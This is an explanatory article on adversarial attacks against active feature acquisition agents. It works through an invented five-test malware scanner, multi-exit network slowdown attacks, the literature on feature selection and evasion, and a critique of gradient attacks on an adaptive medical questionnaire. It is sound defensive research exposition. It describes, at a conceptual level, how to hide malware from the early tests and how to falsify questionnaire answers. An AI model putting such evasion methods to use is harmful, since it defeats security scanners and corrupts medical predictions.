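# Adversarial attacks on active feature acquisition: how unread features give an attacker room

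## What is active feature acquisition, and who might attack it?

Active feature acquisition (AFA) is a form of machine prediction in which an agent reads the features of a case one at a time, using the values it has read so far to choose the next feature. It stops and makes a prediction when reading more no longer seems worthwhile. The standard example is medical diagnosis. Li and Oliva (2020), in *Active Feature Acquisition with Generative Surrogate Models*, point out that a doctor starts with few measurements but can order a blood test or an X-ray before making a diagnosis. Each choice of test depends on the earlier results, so two patients may go through quite different tests.

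The agent's acquisition policy is the rule for choosing the next feature to read or stopping. Its predictor turns the features read so far into a label, such as a diagnosis. The usual point of comparison is a full-information classifier, which reads every feature before it predicts a label.

Classical feature selection also reduces the number of measurements, but it uses the same subset of features for everybody. Aronsson, Rahbar and Chehreghani (2025), in *A Survey on Active Feature Acquisition Strategies*, show the advantage of choosing adaptively. Suppose one feature reveals which of, say, fifty others matters for a patient. A fixed subset must contain all fifty-one to be right every time, while an adaptive agent reads only the revealing feature and the one it points to. The idea predates its name, and Aronsson and colleagues trace it to Pathfinder, a medical expert system of the early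 1990s, and to decision trees of the same period that considered the cost of a test before branching on it. Any decision tree is an acquisition policy, because it uses only the features on the branch that a case follows.

Acquiring a feature can be burdensome in many ways. *Slope*, a measurement in a common heart-disease dataset, is very informative, but *Sampling-guided exploration of active feature selection policies* (2026) notes that the patient has to undergo an exercise test to supply it. In other settings, acquiring a feature can try a customer's patience with questions, drain a robot's battery or reduce somebody's privacy. Language models that look things up before answering involve a similar tradeoff.

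### The objective and the decision process

Write o for the set of features the agent has read, x_o for their values, and u for the features still unread. The agent should make this sum small, on average over cases:

L(ŷ(x_o), y) + α · C(o)

L is the prediction loss, which grows as the prediction ŷ(x_o) gets further from the true label y. C(o) is the total cost of the features read, and the weight α converts that cost into units of loss. If α is 0.01 per dollar, a $30 test is worth running only if it cuts the expected loss by more than 0.3.

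Some systems cap the acquisition cost per case instead of using the weight. Schütz, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *AFABench*, a benchmark of AFA methods, call the cap a hard budget and the weighted penalty a soft one, and they warn against comparing methods that use different types of budget. Aronsson and Chehreghani (2026), in *Non-Myopic Active Feature Acquisition via Pathwise Policy Gradients*, reached 94.5 percent accuracy on one synthetic dataset at an average cost of 4.61 with a soft budget, but 86.5 percent with a hard budget of 5. Under a soft budget, the agent can stop early on easy cases and acquire more features on difficult ones.

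Reading features in sequence is a Markov decision process, the standard mathematical description of an agent that moves from state to state by taking actions and collects rewards along the way. Li, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Robust Active Feature Acquisition*, give the pieces in compact form:

- The state is the pair [o, x_o]: which features the agent has read, and their values.
- The action is either one more feature from u, or a special action that ends the reading.
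- The reward is −α times the feature's cost if the agent reads, and −L(ŷ(x_o), y) if it stops.

The rewards over one case sum to the negative of the objective above, so an agent that maximises reward also minimises loss plus cost. The true label and the unread values stay hidden throughout. Reading a feature reveals its value and changes nothing else about the case. Aronsson and colleagues call an environment with this property passive.

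Every practical method only approximates the best action in each state, because there are too many states to compute it exactly by working backwards from the end. Twenty yes/no features, each of which may be unread, yes or no, give 3^20 states, about 3.5 billion, and features with continuous values make the number infinite. Stopping rules are approximate too. The exact rule is to stop when no continuation is worth its expected cost, but many systems instead stop when uncertainty about the label falls below a threshold, or when no unread feature looks informative enough.

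### How the agent chooses what to read

Greedy methods look one step ahead. They score each unread feature i by how much reading it should reduce uncertainty about the label:

U_i = H(y | x_o) − E[H(y | x_o, x_i)]

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty that is zero when one label is certain and largest when all labels are equally likely. The agent has not seen x_i yet, so E averages over the values x_i might take, given what the agent has already read. The score is called the conditional mutual information between the feature and the label. The greedy methods in the benchmark by Schütz and colleagues all divide this score by the feature's cost and read the feature with the highest result.

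A greedy agent, which looks only one step ahead, can take more readings than it needs. *Stochastic Encodings for Active Feature Acquisition* (Norcliffe, Lee and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with d yes/no features and an indicator that identifies which of them equals the label. Reading the indicator and then the feature it names always takes two steps. But the indicator by itself carries no information about the label, so its greedy score is zero. With ten fair-coin features, each ordinary feature scores about 0.007 bits, so the greedy agent reads one of them first and averages 3 − 1/d steps in total, or 2.9 here.

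Norcliffe and colleagues also object that lower entropy does not always mean a clearer answer. Probabilities of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 over three diagnoses have lower entropy than 0.7, 0.15 and 0.15, yet only the second set has a single most likely diagnosis.

Reinforcement learning can plan more than one reading ahead. The agent trains on cases for which every feature value is on file, tries whole sequences of readings, and adjusts its policy towards those that earned more total reward. It can therefore learn that a feature with no immediate benefit is worth reading first. Training is difficult because the reward for a good prediction arrives only at the end of the sequence, which makes it hard to determine which of the many earlier readings contributed to it.

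Schütz and colleagues built a synthetic dataset, CUBE-NM, to measure how much looking ahead helps. One context feature tells the agent which block of other features is informative. With three blocks and no noise, the greedy rule needs 5.69 readings on average and the best policy needs 3.25. With five blocks, the greedy figure rises to 8.94, while the best policy still needs 3.25. In their experiments on the five-block version, however, one reinforcement learner picked the context feature consistently, though not always first, and another never picked it. Across the benchmark's other datasets, greedy methods were often among the best, and several reinforcement learners' results varied widely between runs.

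Researchers have since looked for ways to plan ahead without that instability. Because the training data already contain every feature value, Aronsson and Chehreghani can use calculus to trace how each early choice affects the final loss, and adjust the policy directly. Over 12 datasets with soft budgets, their method scored 0.768 on a combined measure of cost and performance (higher is better), compared with 0.756 for Li and Oliva's reinforcement learner and 0.676 for the best greedy method. Most of the lead over greedy methods came from synthetic data designed to reward planning ahead; on the real-world datasets, the scores were 0.705 and 0.682. Still, on three medical datasets their policy began with screening measurements that had no immediate predictive value and used the results to choose laboratory or molecular tests. *BRiG-AFA* (2026) uses plain regression for the same purpose, estimating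 the final prediction risk backwards from the last reading the budget allows.

In *Active Feature Acquisition by Distilling an Oracle Teacher*, Meng, Ding and colleagues (2026) train a "student" network to reproduce the rankings of a "teacher". The teacher is given the true label and all the unread values, so it can calculate how large the predictor's error would be after adding each candidate feature, and rank the candidates accordingly. The student has only the features read so far, and only the student is used after training. On patients with glioma, a type of brain tumour, it obtained 90 percent of the accuracy gain available from ordering every test, at under a quarter of the cost. The researchers estimate that even an ideal student would match the teacher's first choice only 30 to 53 percent of the time, depending on the dataset, because the features read so far do not determine that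 choice.

Greedy rules are still competitive. In October 2026, *The Lagrangian Structure of Cost-Penalized Active Feature Acquisition* reported that a greedy, cost-aware information-gain rule performed best in its comparison on medical data with test prices in dollars. At a budget of $30, the rule beat AACO, a method that looks further ahead, by 8 percent on the main accuracy measure. An AFA system built today could reasonably use either type of method.

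### The model of unread features

Information gain depends on values the agent has not seen, so the agent has to predict them. Many methods do this with a generative model, p(x_u, y | x_o), a probability distribution over all the unread values and the label, given the values read so far. Similarly, a doctor who hears that a patient has a high fever and a stiff neck has expectations about what a spinal tap will show.

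Li and Oliva observed that this distribution also governs the decision process. After the agent picks feature i, the only uncertainty about the next state is the feature's value, which follows p(x_i | x_o). They train a single model to estimate such distributions for any set of read features, because there are exponentially many sets, too many to train a separate model for each. The model estimates the label and provides an intermediate reward for each reading that lowers the label's entropy, which eases the credit problem described above. It also gives the policy its predictions of the unread values, with the uncertainty of each. Reading a feature would be redundant if the model already predicts its value with high confidence.

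Other methods don't use an explicit model of this kind. *Learning-to-Measure* (Kobayashi, Jing and colleagues, 2025) uses a transformer, the type of network behind large language models, to predict the label of a new, partly read case from records of past cases. A greedy policy trained on top of the transformer picks the next feature. Because the past records are part of the input, the same system can move to a new prediction task without retraining. Aronsson and colleagues class methods that learn directly from simulated episodes as model-free. These methods learn the regularities between features without representing them explicitly as probabilities.

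Nearly all of these methods assume that the cases the agent meets in use come from the same distribution as the training data. Li, Liu and colleagues point out that an agent faced with a patient who has an unknown disease may read an arbitrary set of features and then diagnose one of the diseases it knows. They proposed a detector for such out-of-distribution inputs, meaning inputs unlike those the model was trained on. An attacker can also break the assumption deliberately.

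### Who might tamper with the features

An adversarial attack is a deliberate attempt to make a machine-learning system misbehave. In its standard vocabulary for such attacks, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) distinguishes poisoning, which interferes with training, from evasion, which alters only the input to a trained model. The altered input, called an adversarial example, is close to the original by some measure of distance but changes the model's prediction to suit the attacker. Tampering with the features of an AFA case is evasion, usually meant to produce a wrong label. NIST also lists attacks on availability, some of which drive up a system's running costs, and the equivalent for AFA would be a case that makes the agent order every available test.

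Analysing an attack precisely requires a threat model, which states what the attacker can change, when, by how much and with what knowledge. Attackers rarely control every feature. A patient filling in a questionnaire can misreport any answer but has little influence over a laboratory result. A loan applicant can overstate their income, but another company holds their credit record. Malware authors have more control because they write the whole file that a scanner will inspect, though the disguised program must still work. A website's owner controls nearly everything that an automated visitor reads there.

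Timing matters more for AFA than for a full-information classifier because the agent reads features in steps. A static attacker changes the input before the agent reads anything. The loan applicant who submits a form once is a static attacker, and so is the malware author in the simplest case. An online attacker sees each query and can then alter or erase features the agent has not yet read, but not the values it has already read. The website owner can do this by serving different pages depending on what the visitor has requested so far. The patient can also do this if the questions arrive one by one, by reconsidering what to say after each new question.

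A static attacker falsifies the case before the agent starts reading and then leaves it unchanged, so the environment in the decision process remains passive. With an online attacker, the environment is no longer passive, because the value of an unread feature may depend on which features the agent has already chosen to read.

Attackers also differ in what they know. A white-box attacker has full knowledge of the system, which in AFA includes the acquisition policy and the stopping rule as well as the predictor and its parameters. A black-box attacker can only submit inputs and observe the system's responses. These may still reveal a good deal about the policy, since anyone answering an adaptive questionnaire sees which question follows each answer.

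Finally, the attack budget limits how much the attacker can tamper with the case. It is separate from the agent's budget for reading features. If x is the true case and x′ the altered one, the attack budget may cap the number of features on which they differ or the largest change to any single feature. A cap on the size of changes suits images, where an attacker can shift every pixel by an amount too small to notice. Yes/no answers cannot change slightly, so the natural budget for them is the number of answers the patient is prepared to lie about.

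## What can an attacker gain by changing features the agent has not yet read?

Adversarial inputs are a special kind of out-of-distribution input, made by changing a valid one as little as possible. Li and colleagues proposed a detector for out-of-distribution inputs in a 2021 paper, but they wrote at the end that they could not guarantee their agent would withstand adversarial ones, because "the adversary can easily modify those unobserved features to fool the detector". They called it an open question whether an adversarially robust active feature acquisition model exists. They did not test an attack or give an example of one.

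Two of the four researchers, Li and Oliva (2024), later included the detector in *Distribution Guided Active Feature Acquisition*, a journal-length account of their methods. Its conclusion discusses out-of-distribution inputs, on which they want the agent to "fail gracefully", but does not repeat the remark. Their plans for future work cover data spread over space and time, natural language and general decision making, but not adversaries. The conclusion does not indicate that anyone had since answered the question.

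Taken literally, the remark is puzzling, because the agent's prediction and the detector's score depend only on the values the agent has read. Changing a feature that the agent never reads affects neither, so it is hard to see how the change could fool the agent or the detector.

An attacker can gain from changing unread features in two ways. First, the agent may read them later. A static attacker alters the case before the agent starts, when every feature is still unread, so the altered features may include some that the agent goes on to read. Second, the attacker can change the correct answer for the case, which can make the agent's prediction wrong even if the prediction stays the same.

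### Four attacks on a five-test scanner

As an invented example, suppose a scanner runs up to five tests in a fixed order to decide whether a file is malicious. Each test flags or clears the file and is right 80 percent of the time. The tests err independently among malicious files and among harmless ones. Half of the incoming files are malicious. The scanner stops when it is 90 percent confident of a verdict or runs out of tests.

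Each test flags a malicious file with probability 0.8 and a clean one with probability 0.2, so a flag multiplies the odds that the file is malicious by four and a clean result divides them by four. Starting from even odds, one flag raises them to 4 to 1, or 80 percent. A second flag raises them to 16 to 1, or about 94 percent, and the scan ends. If the first two tests disagree, the odds return to even and the scan continues.

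On untampered files, this scanner runs 2.74 tests on average and is correct 92.7 percent of the time. A full-information classifier that runs all five tests and takes the majority is correct 94.2 percent of the time. Early stopping therefore skips nearly half the tests and lowers accuracy by 1.5 percentage points, which many operators would consider a good trade-off.

An attacker takes a clean file and inserts a harmful payload that only test 5 can detect. Tests 1 and 2 still clear the file, so the scan ends with the verdict "clean". This unseen change alters the correct label but not the prediction, the reverse of the usual adversarial example. It also fits the most literal reading of the 2021 remark, because a detector that scores only the features read must give the altered case the same score as the original.

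Early stopping is only partly responsible for that failure, because a majority vote of all five tests would also clear the file, by four to one. But if tests 3, 4 and 5 can all detect the payload, the majority flags the file, while the scanner still stops after the first two tests clear it. The attacker succeeds by putting the payload where the scanner seldom checks, without falsifying any evidence.

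A different attack starts from a malicious file that all five tests would flag. If the attacker disguises it from tests 1 and 2, the scanner gets two clearances and stops, concluding with 94 percent confidence that the file is clean. It never runs the three tests that would still have flagged the file. If the scanner instead ran all five tests and took a majority vote, the attacker would have to disguise the file from three of them. This attack uses false early evidence and depends on knowing which tests come first, so a random reading order would make it harder.

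The attacker might instead disguise the same file from tests 2 and 4. The results then alternate: flag, clearance, flag, clearance, flag. The odds swing between 4 to 1 and even, so the scanner never reaches 90 percent confidence and runs all five tests before giving the correct verdict at 80 percent. The attacker again makes two changes, but this time the verdict is right and the scanner runs two and a half times as many tests as it should. An attacker who can submit thousands of files might prefer that outcome.

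Steering is possible only if the scanner chooses which tests to run. For example, a scanner might first read a header giving the file's type, then run one group of five tests on documents and another group of five on programs. All five program tests would flag a certain malicious program, and all five document tests would clear it. The attacker changes the header to mark the file as a document. The scanner then stops after two document tests clear the file, without running any program tests. A full-information classifier that flags any file with a majority of flags in either group would still catch the program after this one change, and the attacker would need three changes to defeat it.

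Steering sometimes hurts the agent no more than it hurts the full-information classifier. In the earlier example of fifty-one features, one feature shows which of the other fifty matters. An attacker who alters that feature misleads both systems equally, because the full-information classifier needs it too. The agent is at a disadvantage only if the features it skipped would have revealed the tampering.

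Which of these attacks is possible depends on how the agent stops reading. In the 2021 experiments, Li and colleagues had the agent read a fixed number of features rather than decide when to stop, so that they could tell whether a failed detection came from too few readings or from badly chosen ones. An attacker can't make such an agent read extra features by keeping it uncertain. Changing features the agent never reads and steering its choices would still work, because it leaves most features unread and chooses each one based on the values it has already read.

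### Measurements from networks that stop computing early

Experiments on multi-exit neural networks have produced close analogues of both the wasted budget and the false early evidence. A multi-exit network has classifiers at several intermediate layers. If one of them is confident enough, the network returns its answer and skips the remaining layers. Many AFA agents use the same kind of stopping rule, a threshold on confidence or entropy. But a multi-exit network has the whole image from the start and saves computation rather than feature acquisitions, so the attacker alters an input that is available in full to every exit.

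Hong, Kaya and colleagues (2020), in *A Panda?*, designed an attack called DeepSloth to slow such networks down. They measured a network's "efficacy", which is close to 1 when most images leave at a very early exit and 0 when none leaves early. DeepSloth adjusts the pixels to push the output of every intermediate classifier towards equal probabilities for all labels. Equal probabilities give the lowest confidence and the highest entropy, so no exit meets its threshold. With changes of at most 0.03 per pixel, too small to notice, the attack cut efficacy by 90 to 100 percent. When a small device ran the first layers and sent difficult images to a remote server, the attack multiplied the response time by 1.5 to 5.

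A single perturbation added to any image still reduced efficacy by 5 to 45 percent, so an attacker could compute it once and reuse it. Adversarial training, which adds attacked examples to the training data and is the standard defence against attacks that cause wrong labels, gave only limited protection against the slowdown.

Before building DeepSloth, Hong and colleagues tried existing attacks that aim only for a wrong label. Many of these made the networks stop sooner. One attack on ResNet-56 cut accuracy from 87 percent to 1 percent and raised efficacy from 0.52 to 0.82. On MobileNet, the same method cut accuracy from 87 to 3 percent and raised efficacy from 0.83 to 0.93. The networks reached wrong answers early and with high confidence, much as the scanner does after two false clearances. But a standard attack on a third network, VGG-16, lowered efficacy from 0.77 to 0.55 as well as ruining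 accuracy.

These results show that an attacker who targets a confidence threshold can push confidence to either side of it. They are weaker evidence of how much tampering an AFA agent would withstand. To keep such an agent uncertain, the attacker has to predict which features it will read and plant contradictions in them.

### Why features that usually agree leave an opening

The scanner stops after two matching results because the rest of the tests would probably not change its verdict. That probability is easy to calculate. After two flags, only three clearances in a row could turn the majority around. A malicious file produces three clearances with probability 0.008 and a clean one with probability 0.512, so the chance of a reversal is

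(16/17) × 0.008 + (1/17) × 0.512 ≈ 0.038

Running the other three tests would therefore leave the verdict unchanged about 96 times in 100. This is called the same-decision probability, the chance that a decision would stay the same if the decision maker saw the remaining information. Chen, Choi and Darwiche, in *Algorithms and Applications for the Same-Decision Probability*, propose using it to decide when to stop gathering information and what to gather next, though it is very hard to compute in general.

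The 96 percent figure is correct on average for the ordinary files the scanner was designed for. By symmetry, if two tests clear such a file, there is a 3.8 percent chance that the other three would all flag it. An attacker who disguises a malicious file from tests 1 and 2 produces this combination every time.

The same reasoning applies to agents that use a generative model to skip features they can already predict. The predictions rely on regularities in the training data, which an attacker can break. A change to a feature that the model treats as redundant will probably go unnoticed, because the agent is unlikely to read it. Agents that learned their policy directly from simulated episodes have the same weakness, because those episodes also came from untampered cases.

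Partial observation loses information, and it also helps an attacker. A randomly chosen pair of tests is weak evidence, but accidental errors are equally likely to affect any test. An attacker can change only the features that matter most to the stopping rule.

### Stopping only when the answer is settled

A stricter stopping rule removes the attacker's opening. Under this rule, the agent keeps reading until no possible values of the unread features could change the answer of the full-information classifier f, and then returns that answer.

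This agent is exactly as robust as f. When it stops, f(x_o, z) is the same label for every set of values z that the unread features could have. Their actual values are one such set, so the agent's answer is f(x) for every input, including a tampered one. An attacker with a given attack budget can therefore make the agent give a wrong label if and only if the same budget is enough to make f give one. Altering a routing feature can still change the order in which the agent reads features, but the final label is the one f would give the altered file.

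Under this rule, the five-test scanner stops once three tests agree. It reads 3.63 tests on average, compared with 2.74 under the confidence threshold and 5 for the full majority. Its accuracy is 94.2 percent, the same as the full majority's, and an attacker again needs three changes to clear a file that all five tests would flag.

The guarantee covers only the label. An attacker can still waste the budget by disguising the file from two tests, which can lengthen the scan from three tests to five. The rule also does not improve on f. A payload that only test 5 can detect gets past the majority vote, so it gets past this scanner too.

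How much reading the exact stopping rule saves depends heavily on f. Suppose the full-information classifier rejects a file if any test flags it. The agent can then stop at the first flag, but it must run every test before clearing a file, because the last test might flag it.

Problems of this kind are studied as stochastic Boolean function evaluation, where the task is to find the value of a yes/no function of several uncertain components by testing them one at a time. *Submodular Goal Value of Boolean Functions* (2017) uses the word "certificate" for a set of results that determines the function's value whatever the remaining components are. In research on attacks, a certificate usually means a proof that no attack within a stated budget can change a prediction, so "settling set" is clearer here. The paper considers a greedy method that picks the test with the largest expected gain, per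 unit of cost, in a measure of progress that reaches its maximum only on settling sets. This method resembles greedy feature acquisition with an exact stopping rule, and in general it does not perform well.

Finding a settling set can take many more tests than the set contains. *Approximation Algorithms for Stochastic Boolean Function Evaluation and Stochastic Submodular Set Cover* (2013) gives an example in which the answer is yes if any component is positive, and component i is positive with probability 1/(i + 1). The smallest settling set is nearly always a single positive test, and its average size is below two however many components there are. But the tester does not know in advance which components are positive, so the expected number of tests grows with the logarithm of the number of components, reaching about 7.5 for 1,000 components.

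Correlations between components make the choice of test harder still. *Stochastic Function Certification with Correlations* (2026) traces the difficulty to two sources, the complexity of the function and the structure of the probability distribution. An agent with exact stopping uses the distribution to choose an order that needs few tests, but not to decide whether the answer is settled. An attacker who breaks the usual correlations can therefore only make the agent read more features.

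The exact rule is simple to apply to a linear classifier. Suppose every feature lies between 0 and 1, and the classifier flags a case when b + Σ wᵢxᵢ is positive, where b is a constant and wᵢ is the weight of feature i. Let s be the score from b and the features read so far. The unread features can raise s by at most the sum of their positive weights and lower it by at most the absolute value of the sum of their negative weights. The agent may stop when the whole range of possible scores lies on one side of zero. If an unread feature had a nonzero weight and no upper or lower limit, an extreme value could change the verdict, so the agent would have to read it.

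Neural networks are much harder to check. *Robusta* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2021) notes that it is NP-hard to verify how far an input can move before a network's prediction changes, meaning that no known method does it efficiently in every case. Checking all possible values of the unread features is a similar problem. A practical agent would probably have to use a cautious approximation, so it would often read more features than it needed to.

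### Does using fewer features make evasion easier?

Years before anyone raised the question about AFA, researchers were studying whether a classifier that uses fewer features is easier to evade. Li and Oliva call ordinary feature selection a special case of AFA, "perhaps a stubborn one", because it reads the same features whatever it finds. This earlier research therefore applies to unseen changes and false early evidence, but not to steering or wasted budgets, since the subset never varies.

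Spam filters provide the clearest examples. In *Feature Cross-Substitution in Adversarial Classification*, Li and Vorobeychik argue that feature selection "can open the door" to evasion because attackers can replace a word the filter checks with one it doesn't, such as "money" with "cash", or swap an "o" for a zero. The message still serves its purpose, but the incriminating content is now in features the filter doesn't read. This is close to an unseen change, though the attacker starts from a message that the filter would have caught.

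They simulated such attackers against four types of classifier on two collections of email and one of internet advertisements. Each attacker could submit a limited number of trial messages and would accept only a limited departure from the ideal one. For the Enron email collection, the researchers built filters that used between 5 and 1,000 words from a pool of 3,000. Test error without an attacker typically stopped improving at some number of words, and the best number was generally higher when there was an attacker. Evasion also raised test error, and substitution could raise it further. Their simplest remedy was to merge interchangeable words, such as "money" and "cash", into one feature.

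Zhang, Chan and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Feature Selection against Evasion Attacks*, examine earlier findings that using fewer words can leave a spam filter just as accurate on ordinary mail but easier to evade. They measure hardness of evasion, the smallest number of features an attacker must change to get a malicious sample through, averaged over all malicious samples.

The table gives this measure for the five-test scanner, assuming the attacker knows every test result in advance. A malicious file that the scanner already misses counts as needing no changes.

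| Scanner | Tests read, on average | Accuracy without attack | Hardness of evasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of three fixed tests | 3.00 | 89.6% | 1.41 |
| Stops at 90% confidence | 2.74 | 92.7% | 1.50 |
| Stops when the majority is settled | 3.63 | 94.2% | 2.01 |
| Majority of all five tests | 5.00 | 94.2% | 2.01 |

Evading a scanner that stops at 90 percent confidence takes about a quarter less effort than evading the majority vote of all five tests. But the early-stopping scanner is slightly harder to evade than a fixed set of three tests, even though it reads less. Whether AFA looks fragile therefore depends partly on what the operator would otherwise use. An operator who cannot run all five tests may lose no security by choosing tests adaptively, at least in this example, which leaves out steering.

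Zhang and colleagues proposed selecting features for both accuracy and hardness of evasion. Their method adds or removes one feature at a time, simulates attacks on the resulting classifier, and keeps the choice with the best weighted sum of the two measures. They compared it with ordinary selection on spam, using subsets of 100 to 400 words out of 500 and attackers who could alter up to 20 words. The two methods performed about equally well without an attack, but the new one was always significantly better under attack. Even so, an attacker who altered 20 words, knew which words the filter used and trained an imitation of it on just 500 messages could get past the new method's filter almost every time.

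They also tested malware detection in PDF files, using counts of 114 keywords as features. Attackers could add keywords but not easily remove them, because removing an object may corrupt the file. The new method usually did better again, although many of the differences were not statistically significant when the attacker had full knowledge of the classifier. It had mostly picked keywords that were more common in malicious files, and an attacker who can only add keywords cannot lower a high count to the level of a legitimate file. This suggests that an AFA agent may benefit from first reading the features that an attacker cannot change in the direction they need.

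Bao, Muñoz-González and Lupu (2018), in *Mitigation of Adversarial Attacks through Embedded Feature Selection*, dispute the idea that using fewer features makes a model less secure. They trained linear classifiers on handwritten digits, ransomware and PDF malware, using a penalty that drives the weights of unhelpful features to zero, and then searched for the smallest change that would fool each classifier. On the digits, fooling the full 784-pixel model took three times as much total change as fooling a 10-pixel model. This result agrees with the earlier work, but they consider the comparison unfair because the same total change is a much larger distortion when it falls on only ten pixels.

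They report that, after adjusting for the number of features, the attacker's effort was 4 to 10 times greater against the ten-pixel model, depending on how they measured distance. The lowest figure, for total change, is hard to reconcile with the threefold gap before adjustment, which should become a factor of about 26 in the small model's favour. Accuracy fell by about 4.5 percent. They also found a larger statistical difference between attacked and genuine examples when the model used fewer features, which should make attacked examples easier to detect.

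Much of this disagreement comes from different assumptions about the attack budget. If the attacker may shift every feature by up to ε, a linear score can move by as much as ε · Σ |wᵢ|. Every feature with a nonzero weight adds to that sum, so removing weak features reduces how far the attacker can move the score. If the attacker may instead change only a few features, but completely, the weak ones hardly matter to the attack, and the unaltered evidence they provide makes the decision harder to overturn.

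Results for small changes to many features do favour smaller models. Bao and colleagues found this on the digits, without any adjustment, when they limited how much any single pixel could change. *Model-based feature selection for neural networks* (2023) reports the same for small neural networks. On pictures of clothing, cutting the inputs from 784 pixels to 50 raised the average change an attacker needed to make per pixel by almost 90 percent and lowered accuracy by less than 10 percent.

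For a patient who lies on a questionnaire or a malware author who hides a file from particular tests, the number of falsified features is the more natural budget. The adjusted measure can mislead in such cases. An attacker must falsify both tests that the early-stopping scanner reads, or 100 percent, whereas beating the full majority takes three of five, or 60 percent. Early stopping therefore looks safer by the adjusted measure, even though the attacker has to falsify one fewer test. The tampering may also go unnoticed, because a clean file normally produces two clearances in a row.

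The choice of features matters as well as their number. Wang and colleagues tested "stable" feature selection, which looks for a subset that stays the same when the training data vary slightly. It found such subsets, but the resulting classifiers resisted attacks poorly. Their own system used reinforcement learning to search for features that were both informative and robust, and improved robustness by up to 22 percent at similar accuracy. On one spam dataset, it discarded two thirds of the features during the search and finished with four. It chose those four once, during training, whereas an AFA agent would choose features for each message.

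The effect of feature reduction on robustness remains unsettled even for fixed subsets. In *On the Impact of Feature Reduction Techniques on Adversarial Attacks*, Meymani and Razavi-Far (November 2026) still described it as insufficiently explored across different classifiers and attacks.

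## How well have attacks on an adaptive medical questionnaire worked?

*Adversarial Attacks on Reinforcement Learning-based Medical Questionnaire Systems* (Liu, 2025) reports the most direct published test of an attack on an AFA agent. The target was an adaptive questionnaire that predicts whether a person will die within four years. The attacks overturned an average of 33 to 65 percent of correct predictions, depending on the method. This suggests that the system's predictor is fragile. But no patient could probably have supplied many of the altered inputs, and the experiment did not measure whether reading only a few answers made the system easier to attack.

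### The questionnaire

The attacks targeted AdaptiveFS, which Shaham, Zahavy and colleagues built from the US National Health Interview Survey in *Learning to Ask Medical Questions using Reinforcement Learning* (2020). One neural network, the acquisition policy, picks the questions, and a second, the predictor or "guesser", estimates the probability of death. The system starts with a person's age, sex and race, then asks a few questions, such as whether they have ever had cancer.

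Shaham and colleagues first trained the guesser with every answer visible. They then alternated between training the agent and the guesser, holding one fixed while the other learned. When the agent stops, its reward is the probability that the guesser assigns to the true outcome, so the agent learns to ask questions that help this particular guesser.

Two of their examples show how much can depend on one answer. A 21-year-old and a 26-year-old of the same sex and race gave the same answer to the first question. The agent then asked both about physical limitations, and only the younger reported one. After that, it asked only the younger about days spent in bed and only the older about diabetes. It ended with a 34 percent probability of death for the younger and 17 percent for the older. A false answer to the second question could have changed the rest of either interview.

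Liu rebuilt the system with survey data on 182,630 people, training it on data from 2005 to 2009 and testing it on data from 2010 and 2011. The system could choose from 50 features and ask at most eight questions, and it averaged 4.2 questions on untampered cases. Its accuracy was 89 percent, and its AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen person who died gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen survivor, was 0.86. Liu then attacked 1,000 test cases picked at random from those the system had classified correctly.

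### How the attacks work

A gradient attack calculates how a tiny change in each input would affect the prediction, then moves the inputs in the direction that does the most harm. In AdaptiveFS, the input has two halves. The first half has a slot for every answer, with a zero where the agent has not asked the question. The second half is the mask, which has a 1 for every question asked and a 0 for the rest. The mask shows whether a zero in an answer slot is a real answer or a question the agent has not asked.

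Liu holds the mask fixed and changes only the answer half. The simplest of the six methods, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), takes a single step:

x_adv = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L([x, m], y))

Here x is the list of answers, m is the mask and L is the guesser's loss on the label y. The attack shifts each answer by ε in whichever direction raises the loss. This works only if y is the correct label. The published pseudocode uses "target" for y, but elsewhere in the paper that word means the wrong label the attacker wants. If y were that wrong label, the step would strengthen the correct prediction, so this is presumably a notation error.

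A correction procedure then adjusts the altered answers to fit 247 rules of medical plausibility. If the attack has marked a man as pregnant, for example, the procedure reverses that change and keeps the others.

BIM and PGD take many smaller FGSM steps. DeepFool and the Carlini–Wagner attack search for the smallest change that flips the prediction. AutoAttack combines several attacks, though Liu lists different components for it in the main text and the appendix. All six are white-box attacks. Each ran at seven strengths, from ε = 0.1 to ε = 2, and success rose steadily with strength.

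| Attack | Average success | Lowest | Highest | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 33.1% | 18.4% | 57.4% | 0.06 s |
| BIM | 40.2% | 21.8% | 66.6% | 0.33 s |
| PGD | 44.6% | 23.2% | 71.8% | 0.88 s |
| DeepFool | 48.8% | 27.9% | 79.1% | 2.8 s |
| Carlini–Wagner | 53.9% | 27.8% | 85.2% | 18 s |
| AutoAttack | 64.7% | 36.5% | 91.1% | 47 s |

### How realistic were the altered answers?

The averages give equal weight to all seven strengths, and the largest are extreme. Every feature is scaled from −1 to 1, so ε = 2 covers its whole range. For age, which runs from 18 to 85, a shift of 0.1 is about three years. Changing an age from 20 to 60 takes a shift of about 1.2, which two of the seven strengths allow. Liu acknowledges that a clinician would easily spot such a change and includes it as a worst case. The success rates at the lowest strength, 18 to 37 percent, are therefore a better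 guide to how well a discreet attack would work.

Someone who can edit the numbers inside the system could make small changes, but a dishonest patient could not. Most of the 50 features are yes/no indicators, such as whether a person rates their health as poor. At ε = 0.1, a "no" moves from −1 to −0.9, which matches no answer a patient can give. Changing it to a "yes" requires a shift of 2. The average total change, measured as the square root of the summed squares, was about 0.9 for every method, less than half of that shift. Liu does not mention rounding the altered values to answers that the survey permits.

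The plausibility rules are less reassuring than the headline figure suggests. Liu reports a 97.6 percent success rate in generating clinically plausible examples, but this is the share of combinations of method and strength that passed (41 of 42), not the share of patients. Those 41 passed a first check on physiological limits. Only 35 kept the expected correlations between features, and 40 satisfied all the rules after correction. Correlations are measured across a group of cases, so a batch can pass that check even if some individuals in it have answers that make no sense together. Some of the published rules also concern blood glucose and blood pressure, which are not among the 50 features.

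The system's baseline accuracy of 89 percent is also oddly low. Only 4.5 percent of the people in the data died within four years, so predicting survival for everyone would be 95.5 percent accurate. The system probably does worse because AdaptiveFS trains on equal numbers of deaths and survivals, which makes it predict death more often.

Rebalancing the test set in the same way would also remove the discrepancy, but Liu does not report doing so, and the model's accuracy of 0.89 and AUC of 0.86 make it unlikely. When the classes are of equal size, a model's accuracy cannot exceed its AUC if the true risk rises steadily with its score.

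If the test set kept its natural proportions, at most about 5 percent of the correctly classified cases were people who died. The success rates would then mostly measure how easily an attacker can make a survivor look likely to die. Hiding a real risk of death might be easier or harder, but that would barely change an average taken mostly over survivors.

### Did the attacks exploit partial observation?

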